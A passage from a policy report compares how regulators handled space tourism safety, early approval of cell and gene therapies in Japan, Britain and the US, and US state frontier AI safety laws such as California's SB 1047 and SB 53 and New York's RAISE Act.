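Congress had ordered an independent assessment of whether the industry was ready for regulation, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, delivered it in 2023. RAND recommended letting the bar expire while companies continued to develop voluntary consensus standards. It accepted that companies already have a strong incentive to avoid accidents, because accidents would frighten off customers. But it warned that new companies may lack expertise, that safety measures cost money, and that competitors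 may be reluctant to share information about their mishaps. Later that year, the FAA told Congress that both it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework.

The companies disagreed. In comments on the FAA's report, the agency's industry advisory committee, COMSTAC, wrote that its members who fly people "unanimously agree that the learning period is crucial". It also doubted that the FAA had enough money and staff to regulate passenger safety on top of its licensing work. The industry had begun preparing for this argument early, when COMSTAC (2022) drew up priorities that it hoped would set the ground rules for any committee on the subject.

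The FAA set up such a committee in 2023, as RAND had advised. In April 2025 the committee reported that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework", because the industry was still at an early stage. The FAA and Congress's auditors had criticised companies' slow progress on voluntary standards. The committee replied that the pace might match the industry's minimal growth and how much it still had to learn.

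That may be true with so few flights, and a rule based on today's handful of vehicles could fit later designs poorly. But the argument could also justify indefinite delay. If regulation has to wait for voluntary standards, companies that dislike regulation have little reason to finish the standards. The FAA has conceded that its indicators of readiness have no measurable thresholds, so nobody can show that the industry has met them.

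Congress had not changed the 2028 date by mid-November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *ASD Primary Objectives*, a set of proposals from the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, asks for at least eight more years and for informed consent to continue indefinitely. Part 450 took 20 months to go from proposal to final text. At that pace, even if the bar expires on time, a passenger-safety rule proposed on the first permitted day would not be final until the autumn of 2029.

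### Why bystanders and passengers get different rules

Consent is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Passengers choose the risk in return for a trip to space, while people on the ground are exposed to it without choosing it or getting the trip. Consent also fits Part 450's individual risk limit for neighbouring launch staff, who have accepted some danger by working at a launch site. Their limit is ten times looser than the general public's. But airline passengers and patients also choose to fly or take a medicine, and the government still demands evidence of safety before a company can sell to them.

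The FAA already has to accept an estimate of the chance that a rocket will fail, because expected casualties among bystanders depend on it. This weakens another possible explanation for why only bystanders have a risk limit, which is that regulators can calculate the risk to them but not to passengers. A company with an unreliable rocket can protect bystanders by launching over the sea, but passengers have to be on board. A limit for passengers would therefore force companies to improve the rocket, which is harder and more expensive than choosing an empty route.

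Governments also have their own money at stake. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground abroad, regardless of fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. The treaty does not cover the launching country's own citizens or foreigners taking part in the operation, and American passengers waive their claims against the government. This gives the US government a financial reason to protect bystanders in other countries, but it doesn't explain why the FAA's limit gives the same protection to bystanders in the United States.

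Inherited practice explains the form of the FAA's limit on public risk better than it explains why the limit exists. Military and NASA ranges calculated the danger to the public long before private launches became common, and the FAA copied much of its early rulebook from their standards. Three decades after the 1984 Act, the FAA was still working with the Air Force and NASA to streamline the overlapping requirements (FAA, 2017). But NASA also had long experience judging whether spacecraft were safe enough for astronauts, and Congress did not let the FAA turn that experience into a rule for private passengers.

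The need for permission more directly explains the companies' own behaviour, which none of this accounts for. A company can't launch until it satisfies the FAA about public safety, so it gains from a clear test, even a strict one. It can already carry passengers who have signed the consent form, so a passenger-safety rule would mostly add costs. Firms accepted a numerical limit on public risk, though they asked for a higher one once they had inland launches in mind. They fought to delay passenger-safety rules.

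However, the comparison is flawed because consent and the need for permission predict much the same rules. Congress required proof of safety where strangers bear the risk and allowed flights without it where volunteers do. NASA's purchases help to separate the two explanations. Its astronauts are also volunteers, but a company that wants to fly them must show that its design has no more than a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew. SpaceX accepted that condition, although it carries private customers to orbit without any equivalent limit from the FAA. A customer with the power to refuse obtained a numerical standard for people who had consented to the risk. But NASA also paid for much of the spacecraft's development, which made its standard easier to accept than a regulator's would be.

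## Novel therapies: conditional approval in Japan, licensing in Britain, faster routes in the United States

Patients, like space tourists, can knowingly accept a risk, but most governments also require a company to show that a medicine works before selling it. That takes years, which a patient with a fatal disease may not have, so patients, doctors and companies have asked governments to allow some treatments earlier. Japan and the United States agreed on the condition that companies supply evidence after approval. Britain lifted a ban on one fertility treatment but required most checks before the treatment could be used.

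### Japan's approval with a time limit

In 2012 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University shared a Nobel Prize for work on induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to grow into almost any tissue. Researchers in the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine and companies in the industry group FIRM wanted a quicker route to market for cell therapies. Shinzo Abe's government saw the field as a source of economic growth. The health ministry drafted an amendment to the drug law, which parliament passed in November 2013 and which took effect a year later.

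The amendment lets the ministry approve a regenerative product, such as a cell or gene therapy, before anyone has confirmed that it works. This approval can last up to seven years. Guidance from PMDA, the agency that reviews medical products for the ministry, lists three legal tests. The product must be variable by nature, the evidence must allow a prediction that it will have the claimed effect, and its side effects must not be bad enough to make it worthless.

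The ministry's reasoning appears in 厚生労働省's *iPS細胞製品の承認について* (2026), a set of slides from its device and cell-therapy division. According to the slides, human cells differ from person to person, so companies need a long time to gather enough data to confirm a benefit, whereas a short trial can reveal acute side effects. But the same variability makes small trials unreliable, because the more patients' responses vary, the more patients a trial needs to separate a real effect from chance.

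After approval, the company has to collect evidence on the patients it treats and apply again before the time limit. The approval lapses if the company doesn't apply, but if it applies in time, it can keep selling until the government decides.

### HeartSheet, Collategene and Stemirac

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gave Terumo's HeartSheet a five-year approval in September 2015, after a trial of seven patients with no control group. Technicians grew sheets of cells from the patient's thigh muscle, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five sheets on the failing heart. Terumo then had to compare its patients with similar people who had not had the operation. Signing up hospitals and patients took longer than Terumo had expected, and in 2019 the ministry allowed three more years, according to its *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024).

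The comparison eventually covered 49 treated patients and 102 controls. After adjustment for differences such as age, the treated patients died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the controls. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so the result does not prove that HeartSheet did harm, but there was no sign of the large benefit Terumo had designed the study to detect. Ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat, rose by at least 5 percent within six months in 7.9 percent of treated patients and 16.5 percent of controls.

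Doctors' ratings of symptoms, by contrast, favored HeartSheet. After six months, 67 percent of the treated patients had mild symptoms or none, against 29 percent of the controls. But everyone knew who had received the sheets, and hope can influence a symptom rating far more easily than a count of deaths. Without the control group and the death records, HeartSheet might well have looked like a success.

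Nine of the first 60 patients took the risk of having muscle removed for nothing, because their cells then failed the product's specifications. In July 2024, almost nine years after the conditional approval, the ministry's advisers decided against full approval. They added that the original presumption of benefit "was not inappropriate".

Collategene, AnGes's gene therapy for ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in March 2019. Follow-up failed to reproduce the trial results behind that approval (春夏冬, 2026, *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*, a Japanese news report). AnGes withdrew its application for full approval, and its permission to sell the therapy ended in June 2024.

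Nipro's Stemirac has done better. Doctors take bone marrow from a patient, usually within 31 days of a spinal injury, and the company multiplies its stem cells, which are then infused back into the patient. In the original trial, at a single hospital, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a five-grade scale. Independent specialists objected in *Nature* that the trial had no control group and that many patients recover some function in the months after an injury anyway. The PMDA required Nipro to follow every patient, and the ministry limited the conditional approval to seven years (*Review Report*, 2018).

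Nipro compared 27 patients who received Stemirac for the most severe injuries with 54 outside controls, and 63 who received it for less severe injuries with 125 controls. It applied for full approval in November 2025, six weeks before the deadline. A ministry panel endorsed the application in a closed meeting in October 2026, and Pharma Japan reported full approval on 17 November. Stemirac is the first product to complete Japan's conditional approval route. But according to 春夏冬, neither Nipro nor the ministry had published the comparison's results by 18 October, so outsiders could not judge whether the panel was right.

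### The first products from iPS cells

In March 2026 the ministry conditionally approved the world's first two iPS-cell products, as Jiji Press's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026) reported. Both started in university laboratories, according to *Japan's R&D and Application Practices* (2026) from AMED, the government's medical research agency. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, consists of young nerve cells that surgeons implant in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. ReHeart, from the start-up Cuorips, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure.

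The main efficacy analysis for Amchepry covered six patients. Over two years, four of them improved on a standard movement score, measured after their usual medicine had worn off. Three improved by 11, 17 and 32 points, more than the 8.2 points that the ministry took as the largest placebo improvement. Similar untreated patients typically get worse by about five points. Brain scans also showed that the cells had survived in all six, which is better evidence than symptoms alone. But fetal cell transplants for Parkinson's also looked promising in open trials in the 1990s, and then two American trials that gave some patients sham surgery missed their main goals.

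The evidence for ReHeart is weaker. Only two of eight patients improved on the trial's main measure, a rise of at least 5 percent in ejection fraction after 26 weeks. If ReHeart did nothing, and each patient had the same 16.5 percent chance of improving as patients in HeartSheet's control group, at least two of eight would still improve 39 percent of the time. The ministry relied instead on other measures, including an increase of at least 10 percent in oxygen use during exercise, which four patients achieved after a year. It also cited the survival of all eight, although the trial had no control group for comparison, so it is unknown how many would have survived without the sheets.

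Ministry guidance allows this kind of reasoning. For a progressive, irreversible disease, a clinically meaningful result in some treated patients can be enough to presume a benefit, although some patients in a group of any size are likely to do well.

The follow-up studies are larger but not clearly more demanding. Cuorips plans to compare 75 patients with outside controls. Its main test combines exercise capacity with heart size, whereas HeartSheet failed a test based on deaths. Sumitomo will follow 35 patients without a control group, and the ministry accepts its explanation that blinding the assessors would be difficult. Yet SanBio, which makes the brain-injury cell therapy Akuugo, had already run a double-blind trial in which 46 patients received cells in the brain and 15 had sham surgery (丸山 2026, *再生医療等製品の市販後調査*, slides by a PMDA official).

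Officials were much stricter about how SanBio made the product. The ministry approved Akuugo in July 2024 but barred SanBio from shipping it until the company showed that the commercial cells matched those in the trial. PMDA lists that condition as lifted in December 2025.

### Britain: checks on the clinic and on each patient

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can damage the brain, heart and muscles, and some affected babies die within days. In mitochondrial donation, embryologists move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The donor contributes about 0.1 percent of the child's DNA.

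British law bans clinics from placing an egg or embryo with altered DNA in a woman. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it let ministers make an exception by regulation for techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Most of those who asked ministers to use that power had little to sell. They included a research team at Newcastle University led by the neurologist Doug Turnbull, its funder the Wellcome Trust, and patient charities such as the Lily Foundation, which Liz Curtis set up after her baby daughter died of the disease. The Department of Health drafted the regulations.

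The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had meanwhile asked a panel of scientists to review the evidence. The panel reported in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. Its first report found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but listed experiments for researchers to do before any clinic used them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2012 that if the techniques proved acceptably safe and effective, families could ethically use them. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

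Opponents included churches and campaigners who feared that Parliament was opening the way to genetically designed children. Some also argued, correctly, that Parliament was voting before scientists had finished the recommended experiments, but the vote did not authorise any treatment by itself. The HFEA waited for the panel's fourth report, which supported cautious use only for women unlikely to benefit from ordinary embryo testing. It then licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017.

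Each patient also needs approval from an HFEA committee, which must find both a particular risk that the woman's eggs carry faulty mitochondrial DNA and a significant risk that a child with the fault would develop serious disease. By July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients.

That month the Newcastle team reported eight births to seven women, including a pair of identical twins. Tests found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five of the babies at birth. In the other three, it made up 5 to 16 percent of the mitochondrial DNA, well below the level of about 80 percent at which the disease usually appears. All eight children, the oldest just over two, were developing normally, although some had needed treatment for problems that the team did not attribute to the technique.

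The low levels of faulty DNA in blood are persuasive evidence because that DNA directly causes the disease. They do not rule out later illness, as the proportion can differ between tissues and change with age. The clinic offers follow-up to the age of five, but parents can decline it. Outsiders also waited a long time for results. In 2023, in response to a newspaper's freedom-of-information request, the HFEA would confirm only that there had been fewer than five births.

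The British rule is hard to classify under the four questions from the start of this report. It doesn't set a maximum rate of harm, but the HFEA can refuse a clinic, a technique or a patient, and no treatment can go ahead without its explicit approval. Early checks make particular sense here because the treatment is irreversible, and a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

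American law has no such exception. In December 2015 Congress barred the FDA from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable genetic changes. By then John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had already created an embryo with donated mitochondria. He completed the treatment in Mexico, where a boy was born in 2016. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

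Accelerated approval came out of the AIDS epidemic. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters gathered at FDA headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency drafted a new rule with support from a White House council that wanted less regulation, and finished it in December 1992. Congress later wrote the policy into law.

The rule applies to serious diseases. A company can get approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate measure, a laboratory or clinical sign "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. For HIV drugs the measure was at first a rise in immune cells, and for many cancer drugs it is tumour shrinkage. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

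In 2016 some senators proposed going further for cell therapies with the REGROW Act, which would have allowed five years of sales before a large trial, much as Japan does. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a scientific body, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the industry's trade association, both opposed it. The alliance's opposition counts against the idea that firms always seek the easiest rule. Its members, many of which were already running proper trials, stood to lose if sellers of useless cells discredited the field.

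Congress settled on a milder measure that the alliance supported, the regenerative medicine advanced therapy designation. To receive it, a company needs preliminary clinical evidence that its product could meet an unmet need. The company then gets early advice from the FDA and may qualify for accelerated approval, but it must still meet the same standard of proof. By September 2025 the FDA had granted about half of some 370 requests, and only 13 of the designated products had reached the market.

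### Elevidys

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most can no longer walk by their early teens. Sarepta's treatment, Elevidys, uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened form of the protein. In September 2022 Sarepta asked the FDA for accelerated approval on the grounds that treated boys made this shortened protein.

FDA reviewers doubted that the amount of engineered protein a boy produced after receiving Elevidys could predict how well he would move, and an earlier placebo-controlled trial had shown no significant overall improvement. Outside advisers voted eight to six for approval. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, overruled the reviewers and approved the treatment, which cost $3.2 million per patient, for boys aged four and five who could walk.

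The confirmatory trial of 125 boys was already running, which is less common than it should be. After a year, boys given Elevidys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those given a placebo had gained 1.9, a difference too small to rule out chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time a boy took to stand up, favoured the drug. In June 2024 Marks overruled staff again, granting the drug full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who no longer could.

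In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's Elevidys. A man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus also died. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, then agreed three days later, and the following week the FDA let it resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November the agency removed patients who cannot walk from the label, added its most prominent type of warning about liver failure, and required a safety study of about 200 patients.

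With Elevidys, the duty to run a trial after approval quickly produced a properly controlled one. The FDA then widened access after the trial had missed its main goal. The teenagers who died were in the group for which the therapy had only accelerated approval. A larger trial in older, heavier patients, who receive higher doses, might have revealed the danger before general sale.

Other regulators reached different conclusions from much the same trials. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended refusing Elevidys in July 2025. Japan had conditionally approved it that May for children aged three to seven who can walk, according to PMDA, but limited the approval to three years instead of seven. Chugai, which sells it there, must compare about 100 treated boys after three years with about 170 external controls, 丸山 notes.

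### Treatments for a single patient

A conventional trial is impossible if only one person needs the treatment. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and colleagues in Philadelphia designed a gene editor for KJ's mutation within about six months, and gave the first dose in February 2025 with the FDA's permission. KJ could then eat more protein with less medication.

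Permission for one patient is an exemption, and doctors and parents wanted a general route. In November 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who then ran its biologics centre, described one in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and called it the plausible mechanism pathway. It has five elements:

- doctors can identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease
- the treatment acts on that abnormality or close to it
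- researchers know well how the disease progresses without treatment
- tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target
- the patient's condition improves.

Once a method had worked in several consecutive patients, each treated with a tailored version, a company could seek approval to market it. The company would then have to keep collecting data on lasting benefit, unintended edits and children's development.

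In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on gene editing and some RNA-based drugs that keeps the legal requirement for substantial evidence of effectiveness. An editor can be adapted to another mutation by changing only a small part of it, so the agency is willing to reuse some of the evidence from one version for the next. Families would benefit, and so would the companies that own such methods, since one approval could cover many tiny markets.

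The case for the pathway is strongest where a single faulty gene causes the disease and a test can show that the fault has been corrected. The case is weaker on safety, because five patients in a row without serious harm would still be consistent with a true rate of harm of up to 45 percent. Success also depends on how doctors choose patients and compare them with past cases, especially if a disease varies in severity. The draft would be easier to judge if the FDA stated how many consecutive successes it wants.

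The FDA still refuses some products with thin evidence. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* reports that the agency rejected Replimune's melanoma therapy in July 2025 and again in April 2026. All the patients in the company's trial had also received another cancer drug, so the FDA could not tell which treatment had worked.

### The case for earlier access and the case against

Patients point out that waiting also harms people. A boy with Duchenne who stops walking while a trial runs is unlikely to walk again, even if the trial succeeds. Many people with AIDS died before effective drugs reached them. Earlier access has also brought patients some excellent medicines. In 2001 the FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib, a leukaemia drug, and later trials confirmed its large benefit.

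Critics reply that early approval also gives patients treatments that don't work, sometimes exposing them to surgery or a fatal side effect. It can make the missing evidence harder to get, because patients who can buy the product have little reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine (2025)*, a journal article on HeartSheet, warns that the scheme may commit national health insurance to costly treatments of unclear value. Japan priced Stemirac at about 15 million yen per treatment in 2019, and public insurance has covered ReHeart since September 2026, as Jiji Press' *Another iPS Product Approved for Public Insurance Coverage in Japan* (2026) reported.

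The patients' argument justifies access more than it justifies a full price. A government could let people have an unproven treatment while limiting what the company earns from it until the results arrive. Japan has moved a little in this direction. According to headlines listed with Pharma Japan's *AnGes Alters Strategy for Collategene, Halts Japan Sales for Fresh Submission*, the council that sets insurance prices backed halving the profit element for conditionally approved products in November 2025, and new pricing rules followed in January.

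### Whether companies deliver the evidence

| Route | Evidence before use | Evidence owed later | If the later evidence fails or never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, conditional approval | Small trial that suggests a benefit | Follow-up study within a limit of up to seven years, which the ministry can extend | Approval lapses, or the ministry refuses to renew it |
| Britain, mitochondrial donation | Laboratory research, expert review and a finding of risk for each patient | Voluntary follow-up of children | HFEA can stop further treatment |
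| US, accelerated approval | Effect on a surrogate measure | Confirmatory trial | Product stays on sale unless the company or the FDA withdraws it |
| US, plausible mechanism (draft) | Confirmed effect on the target and improvement in several patients | Data on lasting benefit and safety | FDA would have to act |

Japan has granted eight conditional approvals. One led to full approval, one to refusal, and one to withdrawal by the company. The other five have deadlines between 2028 and 2032. A time limit puts the burden on the company, which loses its approval if it does nothing. But the limit is not much use if the follow-up study is too weak to expose a failure, and an extension can delay the result for years.

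American companies have finished many of their trials, but often late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, including 35 with trials past their planned completion dates. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

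Completing the required trials does not guarantee a benefit either. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn ten, and seven were unresolved. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA had therefore converted at least nine without such evidence, sometimes based on another surrogate measure, though some of those drugs may still help patients.

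Withdrawal is slowest when a company resists. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start confirmatory trials before approval. Congress also made companies report progress every six months and simplified the withdrawal procedure. These changes address late trials and companies that contest withdrawal, but they don't oblige the FDA to withdraw a drug whose trial has missed its main goal. When Elevidys's trial missed its main goal, the agency's own leadership chose to widen access to the drug.

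## AI safety laws written while release needed no permission

Until spring 2026, developers of the most capable AI models could release them in the United States and Europe whenever they chose. Unlike the makers of Elevidys or ReHeart, they needed no rule to reach the market. The invented firm described earlier opposes every rule when it is in that position. Real developers had other considerations, including the prospect of 50 different state laws, and some backed legislators' bills. But the duties that survived were mostly ones leading developers had already taken on voluntarily.

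### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made.

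The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted version of it, test for dangerous capabilities, and guard the model against theft. Companies with safety frameworks already did much of this. But the bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have needed to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who could train a model covered by the bill.

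Even so, no official would have had to approve a release. The developer would have judged the risk, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. A judge deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its competitors. Industry practice therefore influenced the standard even in the strictest of these bills.

Developers disagreed about California's SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a planned enforcement division and penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. In August the legislature removed the division, leaving a nine-member board to approve updates to the bill's thresholds. It also limited developers' fines for unsafe practices to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin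 Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He then asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risk and others check what they disclose.

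### What survived into SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups rather than AI companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the governor's experts for the main provisions. Industry influenced the bill's content largely through the frameworks that companies had already published.

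California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature found that major developers had already made such frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

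Several of the ten subjects that a framework must cover had already appeared in those documents, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards above each threshold, the review before release, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The law sets none of the thresholds. The developer has to describe "how" it approaches each subject, so it could comply on outside testing by explaining that it does very little.

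The bill's sponsors described its demands on large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A rule that fits this description is lenient almost by definition, but sponsors have a reason to understate their bill's demands, and some of its duties did not come from company frameworks. The governor's experts had recommended incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protection and attention to models that a company uses only internally. The law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

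The legislature dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the requirement for a shutdown capability, the duty to identify computing customers, and the statement of compliance that a senior officer had to sign. It added a mandatory outside audit in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

SB 53 kept other duties in a narrower form. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, and it counts a theft as a critical incident only if the theft causes death or injury, leads to a catastrophe, or fits another of the law's categories. So if a foreign government stole a developer's most dangerous model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer could have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

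The whistleblower provisions also shrank. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), with a warning from current and former employees of frontier companies about AI's risks. SB 1047 protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, although other staff can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. An engineer who found a serious problem outside their own job might well hesitate to report it.

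### What developers said about SB 53

The Senate's lists of SB 53's supporters and opponents, compiled on 9 September 2025, include no frontier developer, although Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill the day before. The opponents were mostly business and trade associations, among them the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. Another opponent, the Chamber of Progress, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that detailed safety plans would burden start-ups. It also objected to a $100 million threshold that isn't in the final text. A company can stay silent while its association objects to a bill, then welcome the law once it passes. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

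In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code or agreed to federal testing. The final law contains a limited version of this idea. It allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule as meeting its incident-reporting duty. Others also wanted fewer overlapping rules, so the resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI's letter led to the provision.

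The law is also lighter on smaller competitors. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, need a framework. Those that pass the computing threshold but earn less have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, a leading firm should prefer a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more. Anthropic's endorsement of the law is only weak evidence against the theory, because the law costs Anthropic little too.

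### New York copies California, and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. It kept the most important sentence of SB 1047, which barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. National Law Review explains critical harm as harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Developers' protocols had to contain protections that would "appropriately reduce" that risk, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. This at least let a court judge a protocol by something other than the developer's own intentions.

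Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk". The legislature deleted the ban instead of making it more specific, and replaced much of the Act with California's wording, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed, and both called for a federal law.

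New York did not copy everything, keeping a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which follows the same template but makes large developers hire independent auditors. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors who fail in their duties can face penalties themselves. The legislature passed the bill in late spring 2026, shortly before the federal government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June, so it only just belongs with the earlier laws.

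| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | No | Removed before signing | No | Yes |
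| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for staff who handle critical risks | Removed before signing | No | Yes |

The figure for Illinois's incident-reporting deadline comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but CSIS gives 15 days. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

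### Why the laws resemble company practice

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine texts, including these state bills, the EU code and a model law that Anthropic published in 2025. It found that the states' most demanding bills had failed, "whereas more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Nearly every text required a published framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. After SB 53 passed, other states moved towards its wording, which CSIS calls a possible lock-in effect.

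The same few developers, academics and advocacy groups took part in several of the negotiations and borrowed from each other, so CSIS does not present the laws as simply dictated by companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on Europe's code. Most of the American bills use the computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Coglianese and Lazer would explain the result more charitably. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, so a legislature might reasonably require safety plans instead of specific results. That could justify deleting a ban on "unreasonable risk", especially one that left developers to guess how much risk a court would tolerate.

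Immature science doesn't explain the other deletions. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests in its own framework without measuring the probability of a catastrophe. Immature science also doesn't explain why a whistleblower's protection should depend on their job, or why a state should not hear about stolen weights until someone is injured. Resistance from industry explains these changes better. According to CSIS, the audit requirement in RAISE met fierce opposition, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, and fear of losing another must have mattered too.

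### Europe's Code of Practice

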